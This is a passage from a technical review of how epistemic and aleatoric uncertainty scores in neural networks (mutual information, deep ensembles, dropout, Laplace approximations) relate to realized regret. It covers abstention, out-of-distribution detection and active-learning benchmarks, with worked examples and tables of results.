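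*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* tests mutual information in two problems simple enough for exact inference. In one, the data are tosses of a fair coin and the model has a Beta prior (a Dirichlet distribution with two classes) on the probability of heads. In the other, the data come from a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, and the model has to learn both. The experiment uses training sets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations and averages the results over 50 random seeds.

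The target in this test is the fall in predictive entropy that infinite data would bring. The paper proves that mutual information is a Bayes estimator of this fall and that A is a Bayes estimator of the entropy that would remain. The proof assumes that the model updates by Bayes' rule and that infinite data would identify a single setting of the parameters. Both problems meet these conditions, but the estimates are far off when n is small because they depend on the model's predictions of future data, which are poor after only a few observations.

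With a uniform prior, after one toss of the coin the model gives the side that came up a probability of 2/3, so T is 0.92 bits, A is 0.72 and E is 0.20. On average under its posterior, infinite data would therefore lower the model's entropy by 0.20 bits. The entropy will actually rise by 0.08 bits, because a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. That is the highest possible value, so more data can never lower the entropy in the long run, although E always implies a fall.

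As an estimate of realized regret, the same score does much better:

| Tosses seen | Average E (bits) | Average realized regret (bits) | Average error of E as a forecast of the fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.085 | 0.279 |
| 10 | 0.057 | 0.056 | 0.109 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.014 |

After ten tosses, E almost exactly matches the realized regret on average, but it is a poor guide to the regret for any particular set of ten. E is 0.06 bits whether five or two of the tosses were heads. With five heads, the model predicts 0.5 and the realized regret is zero, while with two heads the realized regret is 0.21 bits.

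The mismatch after one toss comes from the prior. A uniform prior gives weight to heavily biased coins, for which the regret would be larger. If the coin landed heads 99% of the time, the average regret after one toss would be 0.52 bits. E is correct as an average over all the coins in the prior, and a fair coin's regret is below that average. After ten tosses, the prior barely matters here. A neural network has far more parameters, and people choose a standard Gaussian prior on each weight for convenience, not because they know which functions it favours.

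The paper also compares E with the information that the next observation actually provides about the parameters. E was closer to this short-run quantity than to the long-run fall in entropy, which may help explain why BALD chooses useful data.

### An error that every network shares

Suppose the wall from the earlier example is really 5.5 metres away. The five networks estimate between 4.8 and 5.2 metres, with a mean of 5.0, so the realized regret under squared loss is 0.25 square metres, while E is 0.02. Adding the same amount to every network's prediction does not change E, so no measure of spread can reveal an error that all the networks share.

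The error often ends up in A instead. A network with a variance output learns the average squared error at inputs like x, which includes the squared bias. If the true noise variance is 0.09, the learned variance will be about 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34. Then T is 0.36, close to the true expected loss of 0.34, although A, the noise estimate, makes up nearly all of it. A system that abstains when T is high would handle this input correctly, but one that uses E to decide where to add data or improve the model would miss it.

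Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show this happening in a regression problem with one input between 0 and 1. The true curve is sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) and the noise variance is x⁴. Below x = 0.4 the curve is hard to learn and there is almost no noise, while above it the curve is smooth and the noise is large. Deep ensembles miss the curve on the left, report high aleatoric uncertainty there, and report low epistemic uncertainty. (The derivation in their main text counts the noise twice, but the appendix has the right formula.)

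A network with enough units could represent this curve, so the model class isn't the main problem. Jiménez and colleagues blame regularization, which uses techniques such as weight decay and early stopping to keep a network from fitting noise. Regularization makes networks trained on limited data more alike and pulls them towards smoother functions. This lowers E even where the bias, and with it the regret, grows.

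To measure the bias, they repeatedly drew new training sets from the known process, retrained, and compared the average prediction with the true curve. With 100 training examples, the results for four methods were:

| Method | Reported E | Average bias | Square of the average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.147 | 0.022 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.190 | 0.036 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.179 | 0.032 |
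| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.133 | 0.018 |

Jiménez and colleagues compare the second and third columns and conclude that the bias is often larger than the epistemic estimate. But E is a squared quantity and the bias is not, so the two are in different units. The last column allows a fairer comparison. It is if anything an underestimate, because the average of the squared biases is at least the square of their average. For the deep ensemble, the squared bias is still at least three times E.

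In the lower two rows, E is too high rather than too low. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a sampling method that would draw from the exact posterior if run long enough. Yet E is above 2, even though the true curve stays between −1 and 1 and a system that always predicted zero would therefore have a regret of at most 1. Jiménez and colleagues attribute these large values to a failure to learn the data, which seems right. But the values undercut their advice to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty. That advice fits ensembles and dropout, where E was too low, but for two of the methods in their table, the estimate is far above the reducible uncertainty.

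If the model class lacks the true function, even the meaning of "reducible" becomes less clear. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* notes that a well-specified Bayesian model ends up with the same predictions for any choice of training inputs that densely covers the input space. With a misspecified model or inexact updating, the final predictions depend on which inputs were in the data.

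### What the spread of an ensemble contains

The members of a deep ensemble all train on the same data, so their spread reflects only the randomness of training, which Jiménez and colleagues call procedural uncertainty. The spread does not include data uncertainty, which is how much the predictions would change with a different training set from the same process.

To separate the two, they drew 20 training sets and trained 10 networks on each. The variance across all 200 networks averaged 0.041 with 100 training examples and 0.013 with 500. The variance within a deep ensemble of ten networks was 0.007 and 0.004. For a real regression problem, where they couldn't draw new data at will, they split a large data set into 100 separate parts of 12,067 examples, trained five networks on each, and reached similar conclusions. In the synthetic problem with 100 examples, a bootstrap ensemble, which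 trains each member on a resampled version of the data, did no better than the deep ensemble. Its variance was 0.006, even though resampling should capture some of the data uncertainty.

The mismatch with regret is worse than these figures suggest. Averaged over possible training sets, the regret of an ensemble of M networks under squared loss is

squared bias + data variance + (procedural variance) / M.

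Averaging the members removes most of the procedural variance, which is the only part their spread measures. With a very large ensemble, E is the procedural variance and the regret contains none of it. E can then track the regret only if the procedural variance rises and falls with the remaining parts from one input to the next. There is some evidence that it does, since Jiménez and colleagues found a strong correlation between the procedural and data parts in the synthetic problem. A deep ensemble's score may therefore rank inputs sensibly even when its value is a poor estimate of the regret.

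Wimmer and colleagues studied the same question in image classification. They used ensembles of ten networks and ten samples from a Laplace approximation, training on between 1% and 100% of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photos of ten kinds of object). They averaged each score over the test images and over three runs. In three of the four combinations of method and dataset, A started high and fell as the training set grew, and E was low even when the training set was too small for good accuracy. Only with the Laplace approximation on MNIST did the scores behave roughly as they had expected.

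The falling aleatoric scores need not be an error, for the reason given earlier, but the low epistemic scores are harder to defend. The same networks became much more accurate with more data, so much of their early loss was reducible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* remarks that, in these results, assuming all the entropy would disappear would have predicted its long-run fall better than mutual information did.

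Wimmer and colleagues also kept the training set fixed and lowered the resolution of the images. At 10% of the original resolution, an image has three by three pixels. Accuracy collapsed and A increased, but E stayed low, again with the Laplace approximation on MNIST as a partial exception. They call this implausible because they expected E to increase too. This evidence is much weaker, because nobody can reliably name an object from nine pixels. The best possible classifier would also do badly, so the regret may well be small.

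The choice of method matters as much as the choice of score. In one test, the task was to say whether a shape was taller than it was wide as rectangles gradually became squares. Uncertainty grew with both methods, but most of it was classed as noise with the ensemble and as ignorance with the Laplace approximation.

### Larger networks with smaller scores

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, report that mutual information shrinks as networks grow. They trained ensembles of ten networks with two hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, varying the layer width and the number of training examples, and repeated the experiment with Monte Carlo dropout. On MNIST, mutual information fell with more data, as expected, but also with wider layers. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks trained on little data, where they expected it to peak. In an ensemble of ten convolutional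 networks, which are better suited to images, mutual information unexpectedly rose with more data when there were fewer than about a thousand training images.

Their expectation that E should grow with the number of parameters is questionable. More parameters allow more ways to fit the data, but E depends on how much the resulting predictions differ. The larger networks in these experiments were also somewhat more accurate, and a better model can reasonably have a lower score. However, E does fail for large networks trained on little data, where more data clearly improved accuracy.

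*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* starts its explanation with ordinary ensembles. It divides 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve, and treats each group's average as one prediction. The mutual information between groups falls as the groups get larger. Total disagreement is the disagreement between groups plus the disagreement within them, and averaging removes the disagreement within groups from the measurement. Under squared loss, averaging m independent networks divides the variance of their predictions by m.

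The average over all 24 networks is the same however one groups them, so the realized regret stays the same and only E changes. The size of an ensemble's score therefore depends on what one counts as a single model, which is a good reason not to read it as an amount of regret.

The paper's hypothesis is that a wide network already averages over many internal parts, so an ensemble of wide networks behaves like an ensemble of ensembles. A theory of infinitely wide networks points the same way. Under suitable conditions, all such networks learn the same function whatever their initial weights, and disagreement vanishes. (One of the conditions is that the outputs before training are small, since otherwise differences between the initial functions survive training at inputs far from the data.)

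As a test, the paper extracts ten smaller networks from one wide network by learning which weights each should keep. Their mutual information nearly matches that of ten separately trained wide networks. This fits the hypothesis, but the procedure rewards the extracted networks for using different weights, so some of the recovered disagreement may come from the extraction. The paper acknowledges that the result doesn't establish the mechanism.

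Graph neural networks make predictions about connected items, such as sensors along a road. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) finds that the members of an ensemble of these networks converge to nearly the same predictions. In classification, mutual information rarely exceeded a tenth of its maximum for the number of classes. The members still agreed when the test inputs came from a different distribution and errors grew. Averaging their predictions on those inputs improved the log loss by less than 3%. On one regression data set, a Gaussian process with much more epistemic uncertainty had a better log loss, so in that case the ensemble's low score underestimated how much remained to learn.

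### Too few networks

Even with a perfect posterior, using a small sample from it makes the estimate of E too low on average, as earlier examples showed for particular losses. The argument given for entropy applies to every loss because it requires only that the generalized entropy H is concave. On average, the estimate of A is correct and the estimate of T is either correct or too low.

For squared loss, the factor of (M − 1)/M given earlier follows from an identity. Let μ̂ be the mean of the M sampled predictions μ_m, and μ̄ the posterior mean. Then

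(1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ̂)² = (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ̄)² − (μ̂ − μ̄)².

If V is the posterior variance, the two terms on the right average V and V/M, so the score averages V(M − 1)/M. Multiplying by M/(M − 1) corrects it. For other smooth losses the same factor is approximately right when the networks' predictions are close together. It fails for 0/1 loss when the posterior mean is near the point where the predicted class changes. In the table, each posterior consists of two equally likely predictions for class 1:

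| Loss | Predictions | Share of the correct E with 5 networks | With 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | any | 80% | 95% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.9 and 0.5 | 81% | 95% |
| 0/1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 62.5% | 82% |

Under 0/1 loss, H has a corner at 0.5, so the shortfall in the last row shrinks in proportion to 1/√M rather than 1/M.

These are averages, and a single small ensemble can do much worse. Suppose 5% of the posterior disagrees sharply with the rest. An ensemble of five networks contains no network from that part 77% of the time, and an ensemble of ten contains none 60% of the time. Wimmer and colleagues make the same point about unlikely predictions in general. Dropout needs only more passes through one network to draw more samples, but these bring the score closer to its value under the dropout approximation, which may be far from the true posterior.

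### Checking E against labels

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a way to test epistemic scores with ordinary labelled data. The test groups inputs for which a model has the same second-order distribution over the probability of class 1. The model is epistemically calibrated if, in every group, the share of inputs that belong to class 1 equals the mean of that distribution. Ordinary calibration groups inputs only by the mean, so it can miss a model whose mean is too high where its networks agree and too low where they disagree.

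Hoarau proves that the definition is equivalent to a statement about variance: if one samples a network, the expected squared distance between its prediction and the group's class share must equal the variance of the second-order distribution. This sounds like a test of whether E has the right size, but it isn't one. For a distribution with mean m and variance V, and a class share r, the expected squared distance is

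V + (m − r)².

V appears on both sides of the condition and cancels, leaving m = r. Suppose that for every coin, a model gives equal weight to two probabilities of heads, 0.1 and 0.9, and that all the coins are fair. The mean is 0.5 and half the tosses are heads, so the model is epistemically calibrated. E is 0.16, but the realized regret is zero because 0.5 is the true probability.

What Hoarau calls an impossibility theorem states that, in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread carries no information about the label beyond what the mean provides. This follows almost directly from the definition. Hoarau presents it as a complement to the argument of Jiménez and colleagues, since the spread of such a model cannot reveal a bias. That is true of any systematic gap between the mean and the class share, because calibration rules such gaps out. But the spread can still carry information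 about regret. For example, suppose one bag holds fair coins, and in another bag half the coins always land heads and half always land tails. If nobody can tell the coins within a bag apart, the right prediction for the next toss is 0.5 for both bags. Relative to each coin's own probability, the regret is zero for the first bag and 0.25 for the second.

In the same example, the average realized regret within a group is the variance of the true probabilities plus (m − r)², and E is right when this sum equals V. Testing this requires at least two independent labels per input. One label gives only r, but two also give the variance, because the share of inputs where both labels are class 1 is the average squared probability. Paplhám and colleagues therefore use data sets in which many people labelled each image.

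Hoarau's error measure sorts inputs into bins according to the predictions of all the networks and compares the two sides of the variance condition in each bin. On a simple problem with two overlapping Gaussian classes, Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated, and a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) did worst among the methods built on a spread of predictions. On CIFAR-10, split into ten yes-or-no problems, Monte Carlo dropout and a closely related method did well, while logistic regression, which is limited to straight boundaries, did badly. Because V cancels, these rankings probably reflect how well the averaged probabilities match the labels more than how well E matches the regret.

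### Adjusting the spread after training

Temperature scaling, the usual correction for overconfident probabilities, divides the logits by a constant chosen on validation data. When applied to an ensemble's average prediction, a single constant makes all predictions more confident or all of them less confident. It therefore can't correct both errors in an ensemble that is underconfident near its training data and overconfident far from it.

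Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, therefore use two constants. If f_m are the logits of network m and f̄ is the average over networks, the adjusted logits are

(f̄ + c₂(f_m − f̄)) / c₁.

The temperature c₁ makes every network more or less confident, while c₂ increases or decreases the disagreement between them. Suppose there are two classes, and the logit for class 2 is always 0. At one input, two networks both give class 1 a logit of 2. At another, one network gives it 0 and the other gives it 4. The average probability of class 1 is 0.88 at the first input and 0.74 at the second. Setting c₂ to 2 doubles the gap between the networks' logits, which leaves the first average at 0.88 and lowers the second to 0.56.

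The method tries a grid of values for c₁ and c₂ and keeps the pair with the lowest log loss on the validation set. In tests on text classification, it lowered the log loss by up to 15% compared with existing methods, and an adjusted ensemble of five could do better than a temperature-scaled ensemble of 50. If the original ensembles had been epistemically calibrated, their averages would already have been the best reports one could compute from the networks' predictions, so no choice of c₁ and c₂ would have helped.

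Better probabilities lower the realized regret, which is useful whether or not E is accurate. But the validation loss depends on the networks only through their average prediction, so minimizing it selects a c₂ that improves the average, which need not make the remaining spread match the remaining regret. Also, c₂ only scales existing disagreement. Where all the networks make the same mistake, f_m − f̄ stays zero for any c₂.

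## Which tasks the scores serve: abstaining, detecting unfamiliar inputs and choosing data

Researchers usually judge epistemic scores by how well they work on practical tasks, because the regret can't be measured on an ordinary test set. Common tasks are abstaining from risky predictions, detecting inputs unlike the training data, and choosing which inputs to label. Each task has its own ideal score, and E is ideal only for some versions of these tasks.

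### Abstaining

A system should abstain where T is highest to keep its average loss low on the cases it answers, or where E is highest to keep its average regret low. Hofman and colleagues prove the first rule for a system whose coverage is not fixed in advance. They order all n inputs, let the system answer the first k, and average the resulting losses over every k from 1 to n. The input in position j enters every average from k = j onwards, so its total weight is 1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n. This weight falls as j rises, so the inputs with the lowest expected loss should come first.

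Paplhám and colleagues solve the mixed case, where a system should answer as many inputs as possible while keeping its average loss below one limit and its average regret below another. Their proof attaches a price to each limit, ν_r for loss and ν_γ for regret, and a limit that does not bind has a price of zero. The best rule then answers an input when ν_r T\* + ν_γ E\* is below some constant, where the stars denote the realized quantities. Substituting T\* = A\* + E\* and rescaling the weights to add up to one gives the condition

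(1 − λ) A\* + λ E\* ≤ τ, with λ = (ν_r + ν_γ) / (2ν_r + ν_γ).

The weight λ always lies between ½ and 1. At ½ the rule is a threshold on T\*, and at 1 it is a threshold on E\*. Noise never counts for more than regret, because the limit on loss charges for both equally and the limit on regret charges only for E\*. The same family of rules is optimal for a system that minimizes its loss or its regret at a required coverage. (The theorem assumes that inputs rarely tie. Under 0/1 loss many inputs have a regret of exactly zero, and the best rule may have to pick at random among them.)

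If the model's values are the true ones, the first patient from the clinic has A = 0.44 and E = 0.30, and the second has A = 0.78 and E = 0. At λ = ½ their scores are 0.37 and 0.39, so the clinic refers the second patient before the first. The order reverses once λ exceeds 0.53, so a fairly small concern about regret is enough to change who gets referred.

The theory also says that T should come from the loss by which people judge the system. Hofman and colleagues tested this with random forests on two tabular data sets. In one of these tests, the average loss over all levels of coverage was:

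| Loss that judges the system | T from log loss | T from Brier score | T from 0/1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.942 |
| Brier score | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.356 |
| 0/1 loss | 0.234 | 0.217 | 0.204 |

Matching the score to the loss clearly helps only in the last row, where the standard deviations over three runs are about 0.004. In the first two rows, the matched score ties with another score. Using the wrong part of the uncertainty was about as harmful as using the wrong loss. In the last row, abstaining based on the epistemic score for 0/1 loss gave 0.233.

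On CIFAR-10 the choice of loss made almost no difference. The two most probable classes together had 98.9% of the probability on average, and with only two classes the three totals rank inputs identically.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

In out-of-distribution detection, a system has to flag inputs that come from a different source than its training data. Let p_id(x) be the density of familiar inputs and p_ood(x) the density of unfamiliar ones, and suppose that a false alarm costs c₁ and a miss costs c₂. Flagging everything at x adds c₁ p_id(x) to the expected cost, and flagging nothing there adds c₂ p_ood(x). The system should therefore flag x when

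p_ood(x) / p_id(x) > c₁ / c₂.

By a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this ratio also catches the most unfamiliar inputs for any permitted rate of false alarms.

The ratio doesn't depend on labels or a loss, so it doesn't always match E. Digits in an unusual typeface are unfamiliar, but if every network reads them correctly and with the same confidence, E is zero. A smudged digit from the usual source is familiar, but the networks may still disagree about it, which makes E positive. More training data also lowers E without changing either density.

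Among the epistemic scores, mutual information nevertheless does best in the experiments of Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, an earlier version of the paper with the abstention tests. The figures below, a selection from their results, are the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one:

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Method | Mutual information | Brier score | 0/1 loss |
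|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (other objects) | Ensemble | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | Dropout | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.701 |
| ImageNet | SVHN | Dropout | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.857 |
| Food101 | Places365 (scenes) | Dropout | 0.987 | 0.803 | 0.917 |

With ten classes, mutual information does only slightly better than the Brier score. Under dropout, the gap is larger with more classes. On Food101 (101 classes), the Brier score does worse than even 0/1 loss on all three sets of unfamiliar images. On ImageNet (1,000 classes), it does worse than 0/1 loss only on SVHN, and on one of the other three sets it comes close to mutual information (0.688 against 0.711).

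In the later version of the paper, Hofman and colleagues suggest that mutual information may detect unfamiliar inputs best because log loss penalizes overconfidence. The number of classes probably matters too. Suppose that for an unfamiliar image, one network spreads its probability evenly over 100 classes and a second spreads it evenly over 100 different ones. The mutual information is 1 bit, but the Brier score's epistemic term is only 0.005, because each class's probability is tiny and so is its variance. For a familiar image, suppose the two networks give the right class 0.9 and 0.7 and give the rest to one other class. The mutual information is then 0.05 bits and the Brier term is 0.02. The 0/1 score is 0.005 for the unfamiliar image and zero for the familiar one, so only the Brier score wrongly ranks the familiar image as more uncertain.

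Mutual information is still not an estimate of the density ratio. Hofman and colleagues warn that the ranking of scores may depend on which unfamiliar images the experimenter picks.

### Choosing which inputs to label

Active learning usually aims to retrain the model so that its expected loss is as low as possible. If only one more input can be labeled, the ideal choice is the one with the largest expected error reduction, which is how much the average loss over all future inputs is expected to fall once the model has retrained on the new label. Retraining does not change the noise, so average regret is expected to fall by the same amount.

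E, by contrast, is the current model's expected regret at one input. It does not account for how common such inputs are or how much the model would learn from one noisy label.

A small example under squared loss separates the scores. A model estimates the mean outcome in each of three groups of inputs, with Gaussian beliefs and known noise, and labels from one group reveal nothing about the others. One label lowers the epistemic uncertainty in its group by E²/T. Multiplying by the group's share of future inputs gives the expected error reduction, as the model sees it:

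| Group | Share of future inputs | A | E | T | Mutual information (bits) | Expected error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1.16 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 60% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 39% | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.156 |

Selecting by T gives group 3, where noise would obscure most of the information in a label. Selecting by E or mutual information gives group 1, which rarely occurs. The best choice is group 2, although it has the lowest T and E.

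Mutual information, the BALD score, is ideal for choosing data when the aim is to learn the weights, but only for one label at a time. Paplhám and colleagues note that the labels in a batch can provide overlapping information, so the fifty inputs with the highest scores need not make the most informative batch of fifty. If they are near-copies of one image, the later labels add little.

Expected error reduction is hard to compute for a neural network. It requires retraining the model for every candidate input and every label that input might receive, and it requires the true label probabilities, which are unknown. In practice, people use a score computed from the current model instead.

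The 0/1 score seems to be a good fallback for systems judged by their error rate. Hofman and colleagues trained small dropout networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and several sets of medical images. For the digits, they began with 100 labelled images and, in each of 50 rounds, added the 100 with the highest epistemic score. On the data sets shown, choosing images by the 0/1 score led to a lower error rate for the same number of labels than choosing by mutual information or the Brier score.

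Their explanation is that a label helps most where the networks disagree about the top class. This fits the theory reasonably well. The 0/1 score at an input is the expected gain in accuracy there from knowing the true weights, and when the candidates and the test images come from the same source, an uncertain image probably resembles other uncertain ones. But this is a rule of thumb, because the score ignores the rest of the input distribution, as E does in the table.

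Methods that look one label ahead under 0/1 loss can assign zero value to every label when no single label could change a prediction. Ranking inputs directly by E avoids this problem because E stays positive in that case.

### Why BALD can beat entropy

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* reports active-learning experiments in which BALD was a better score for choosing data than predictive entropy, although predictive entropy tended to be a better forecast of the long-run fall in a prediction's entropy. So even if epistemic uncertainty is defined as what more data would remove, a score can forecast that reduction better and still be worse for choosing data.

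Entropy can be the better forecast when the labels have little noise, because nearly all the entropy then eventually disappears. The paper attributes BALD's success to the short horizons of active learning, where what matters is how much the model will learn from the next label. BALD can also be read as an estimate of the true expected information that the next observation provides about the weights, where "true" means averaged over the labels that the world would supply rather than those the model predicts.

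In the fair-coin example, BALD after one toss is 0.197 bits, while the next toss will provide an average of 0.123 bits about the coin's bias. BALD overestimates this quantity by 0.07 bits and the long-run fall in entropy by 0.28 bits. The paper found the same pattern in its Gaussian problem but does not claim that it holds everywhere.

A good long-run forecast can also be a poor guide because the entropy at an input may fall when labels are collected elsewhere. Even a perfect forecast of that fall would not show which label causes it. The ambiguous digit from earlier has the maximum entropy for two classes but a BALD score of zero.

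BALD still isn't the best score when the goal is prediction, because it counts information about any weight, including weights that affect only rare inputs, as with group 1 above. The paper cites earlier work by some of its authors in which scores aimed at predictions worked better for choosing data.

### A benchmark with many labels per image

If the ideal scores differ, a method that does well on one task may do badly on another. Paplhám and colleagues first check how much the ideal scores differ when everything is known. They build a regression problem with one input, in which the true curve oscillates quickly on the left, the noise is large on the right, and training data are scarce near the middle. They then use each ideal score to select a fifth of the input range. The overlap between two selections (the part they share divided by the part they cover together) is 0.26 for risk and regret,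 at most 0.01 for risk and any other task, and at most 0.35 for the remaining pairs. The ideal scores contain no estimation error, so better networks would not remove the disagreement.

Their main experiment asks whether real methods show it too. It compares fourteen methods, among them dropout, deep ensembles, the Laplace approximation, evidential networks and several that need only one pass through a single network. The images come from three sources with several labels per image:

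- CIFAR-10H has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.
- DCIC is a suite of image collections, of which the experiment uses eight. The subjects include plankton, tree species and microscopy.
- APPA-REAL has several guesses of a person's age for each photo of a face.

The share of annotators who chose a class stands in for its true probability. For the regret task, each method abstains on the inputs with its highest epistemic scores. The measure is the area under the regret-coverage curve, rescaled so that the ideal ordering gets 0 and a random one gets 1. This rescaling keeps a method from scoring better simply because its predictions are better.

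Each task gives a ranking of the methods. The table compares these rankings with the one from the regret task by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones:

| Ranking compared with the regret task | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret task, networks from another random seed | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Detection, similar images ("near") | 0.18 | not tested | 0.64 |
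| Detection, very different images ("far") | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Abstaining to reduce loss | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

These figures use log loss, except on APPA-REAL, where they use absolute error. The DCIC medians exclude three collections because their regret rankings varied too much between seeds.

The correlation of 0.18 is imprecise because it comes from only fourteen methods, and the data are compatible with values from about −0.4 to 0.65. But the difference from 0.96 is much too large to be due to chance, and the first row shows that an unstable regret ranking did not cause the low correlation. A method's detection results are therefore a poor guide to how well its scores track regret. The main exception is APPA-REAL, where the two agree moderately.

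On CIFAR-10H, the regret rankings under two different losses correlate at only 0.25 to 0.44, so calling a score "best at identifying regret" is meaningful only for a specified loss.

The correlations in the last row are high because the true risk and the true regret rank the CIFAR-10H images almost identically (correlation 0.99), so any score that tracks one also tracks the other. These networks learned from one label per image, and regret makes up 69% of their risk.

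DCIC allows training on the full annotator distributions, which brings the networks closer to the true probabilities, so what remains is mostly noise. On Treeversity#6, a collection of tree images, the regret share falls from 59% to 23%, and the correlation between the rankings for abstaining and for regret falls from 0.98 to 0.25. T is therefore an adequate substitute for E while a model still has much to learn, but a worse one as the model improves.

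### The true regret as a guide to labelling

The annotator distributions also allowed Paplhám and colleagues to compute the current model's true regret at every candidate image, which is impossible with ordinary data. They then requested labels where it was highest. If active learning were a fair test of how well a score captures regret, this method should have performed best, but it did not.

It generally lost to ordinary scores such as the entropy of the same network's prediction. On DCIC, it was often no better than choosing at random. In the median collection, accuracy averaged over the labelling rounds was 0.2% lower than with random choice when training used annotator distributions, and 4.0% lower when it used one label per image. On APPA-REAL, the true regret beat random choice, with test loss 2.8% and 7.5% lower.

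The three-group example shows how this can happen. An input can have a large regret even if training on it would improve predictions elsewhere only slightly. Under log loss, the largest regrets come from images on which the network confidently disagrees with the annotators, and some of these may be too unusual to help much with other images.

This result is consistent with the success of the 0/1 score. Hofman and colleagues compared the model's own estimates under three losses, whereas the perfect score in this test was the true regret under log loss or absolute error. How accurately a score measures regret doesn't determine how well it guides labelling.

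### Annotators as the truth

Annotators' votes are an imperfect substitute for the true probabilities, partly because each image has only n labels, so the observed shares scatter around the true probabilities. Under the Brier score, this makes the measured regret too high by A\*/n on average and the measured noise too low by the same amount. With fifty labels, 2% of the noise is counted as regret, which is minor unless the regret is itself very small. With ten labels, it would be 10%.

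Even with more labels, part of the measured regret could come from a difference between two labelling processes, because the CIFAR-10 networks train on the data set's original labels and the people who relabelled the test images may disagree about different things. Paplhám and colleagues also point out that their regret compares a network with the best possible predictor, not with the best network of the same kind. It therefore includes errors from a limited architecture and imperfect training, which the spread of a posterior need not reflect. They used one architecture per data set and three to five random seeds.

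### Do correlated scores mean a failed separation?

Aleatoric and epistemic scores often rise and fall together. According to Paplhám and colleagues, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared nineteen methods in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* and found rank correlations of at least 0.78 between the two estimates on standard benchmarks. They concluded that both capture the same uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* interprets such "entanglement" more mildly, as a sign that both scores are inaccurate estimates from finite data.

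Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true components may be correlated too. Networks often make their largest errors on ambiguous images, and then A\* and E\* are both high. With the annotator distributions as reference, the correlation between them under log loss is 0.87 on CIFAR-10H. But for networks trained on annotator distributions it ranges from −0.16 to 0.62 across the DCIC collections, and on APPA-REAL it is about 0.1.

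The reply seems right as far as it goes. A correlation between two estimates is no evidence of failure unless one knows what the correlation should be. The individual results on CIFAR-10H make the same point:

| Method | Correlation of its two estimates | Regret task, epistemic estimate | Regret task, aleatoric estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.999 | 0.153 | 0.152 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.772 | 0.478 | 0.450 |
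| Dropout (rate 0.5) | 0.892 | 0.557 | 0.517 |
| NatPN (density-based) | −0.625 | 1.858 | 0.526 |

Lower values are better in the last two columns. The evidential network's estimates are almost perfectly correlated, and it identifies regret best of all fourteen methods. NatPN's estimates are negatively correlated, and its epistemic estimate does much worse than a random ordering.

For thirteen of the fourteen methods in the table, however, the aleatoric estimate identified regret at least slightly better than the epistemic estimate did, which casts doubt on the usual labels. This can happen on a data set where noise and regret are correlated, so success on CIFAR-10H cannot show that a method has distinguished noise from regret.

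A fairer test needs data on which the true risk and the true regret order the inputs differently. The theorem about mixed goals implies that if a method's two estimates are both good, some weighted sum of them should come close to the best possible trade-off between coverage, loss and regret. Paplhám and colleagues measure the distance from that best trade-off, which they call the Pareto gap, and again scale it from 0 for the ideal to 1 for a random ordering.

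Two of the data sets with stable rankings, Treeversity#6 and a collection of pig images, are clearly cases where reporting two numbers should help. Their median gaps are 0.28 and 0.40. Combining a method's two estimates, with weights chosen on the test data to give the best result, makes the gap only 9% and 4% smaller than using its best single estimate. Current methods therefore gain little from the second number on these data sets, although two data sets are weak evidence for a general conclusion.
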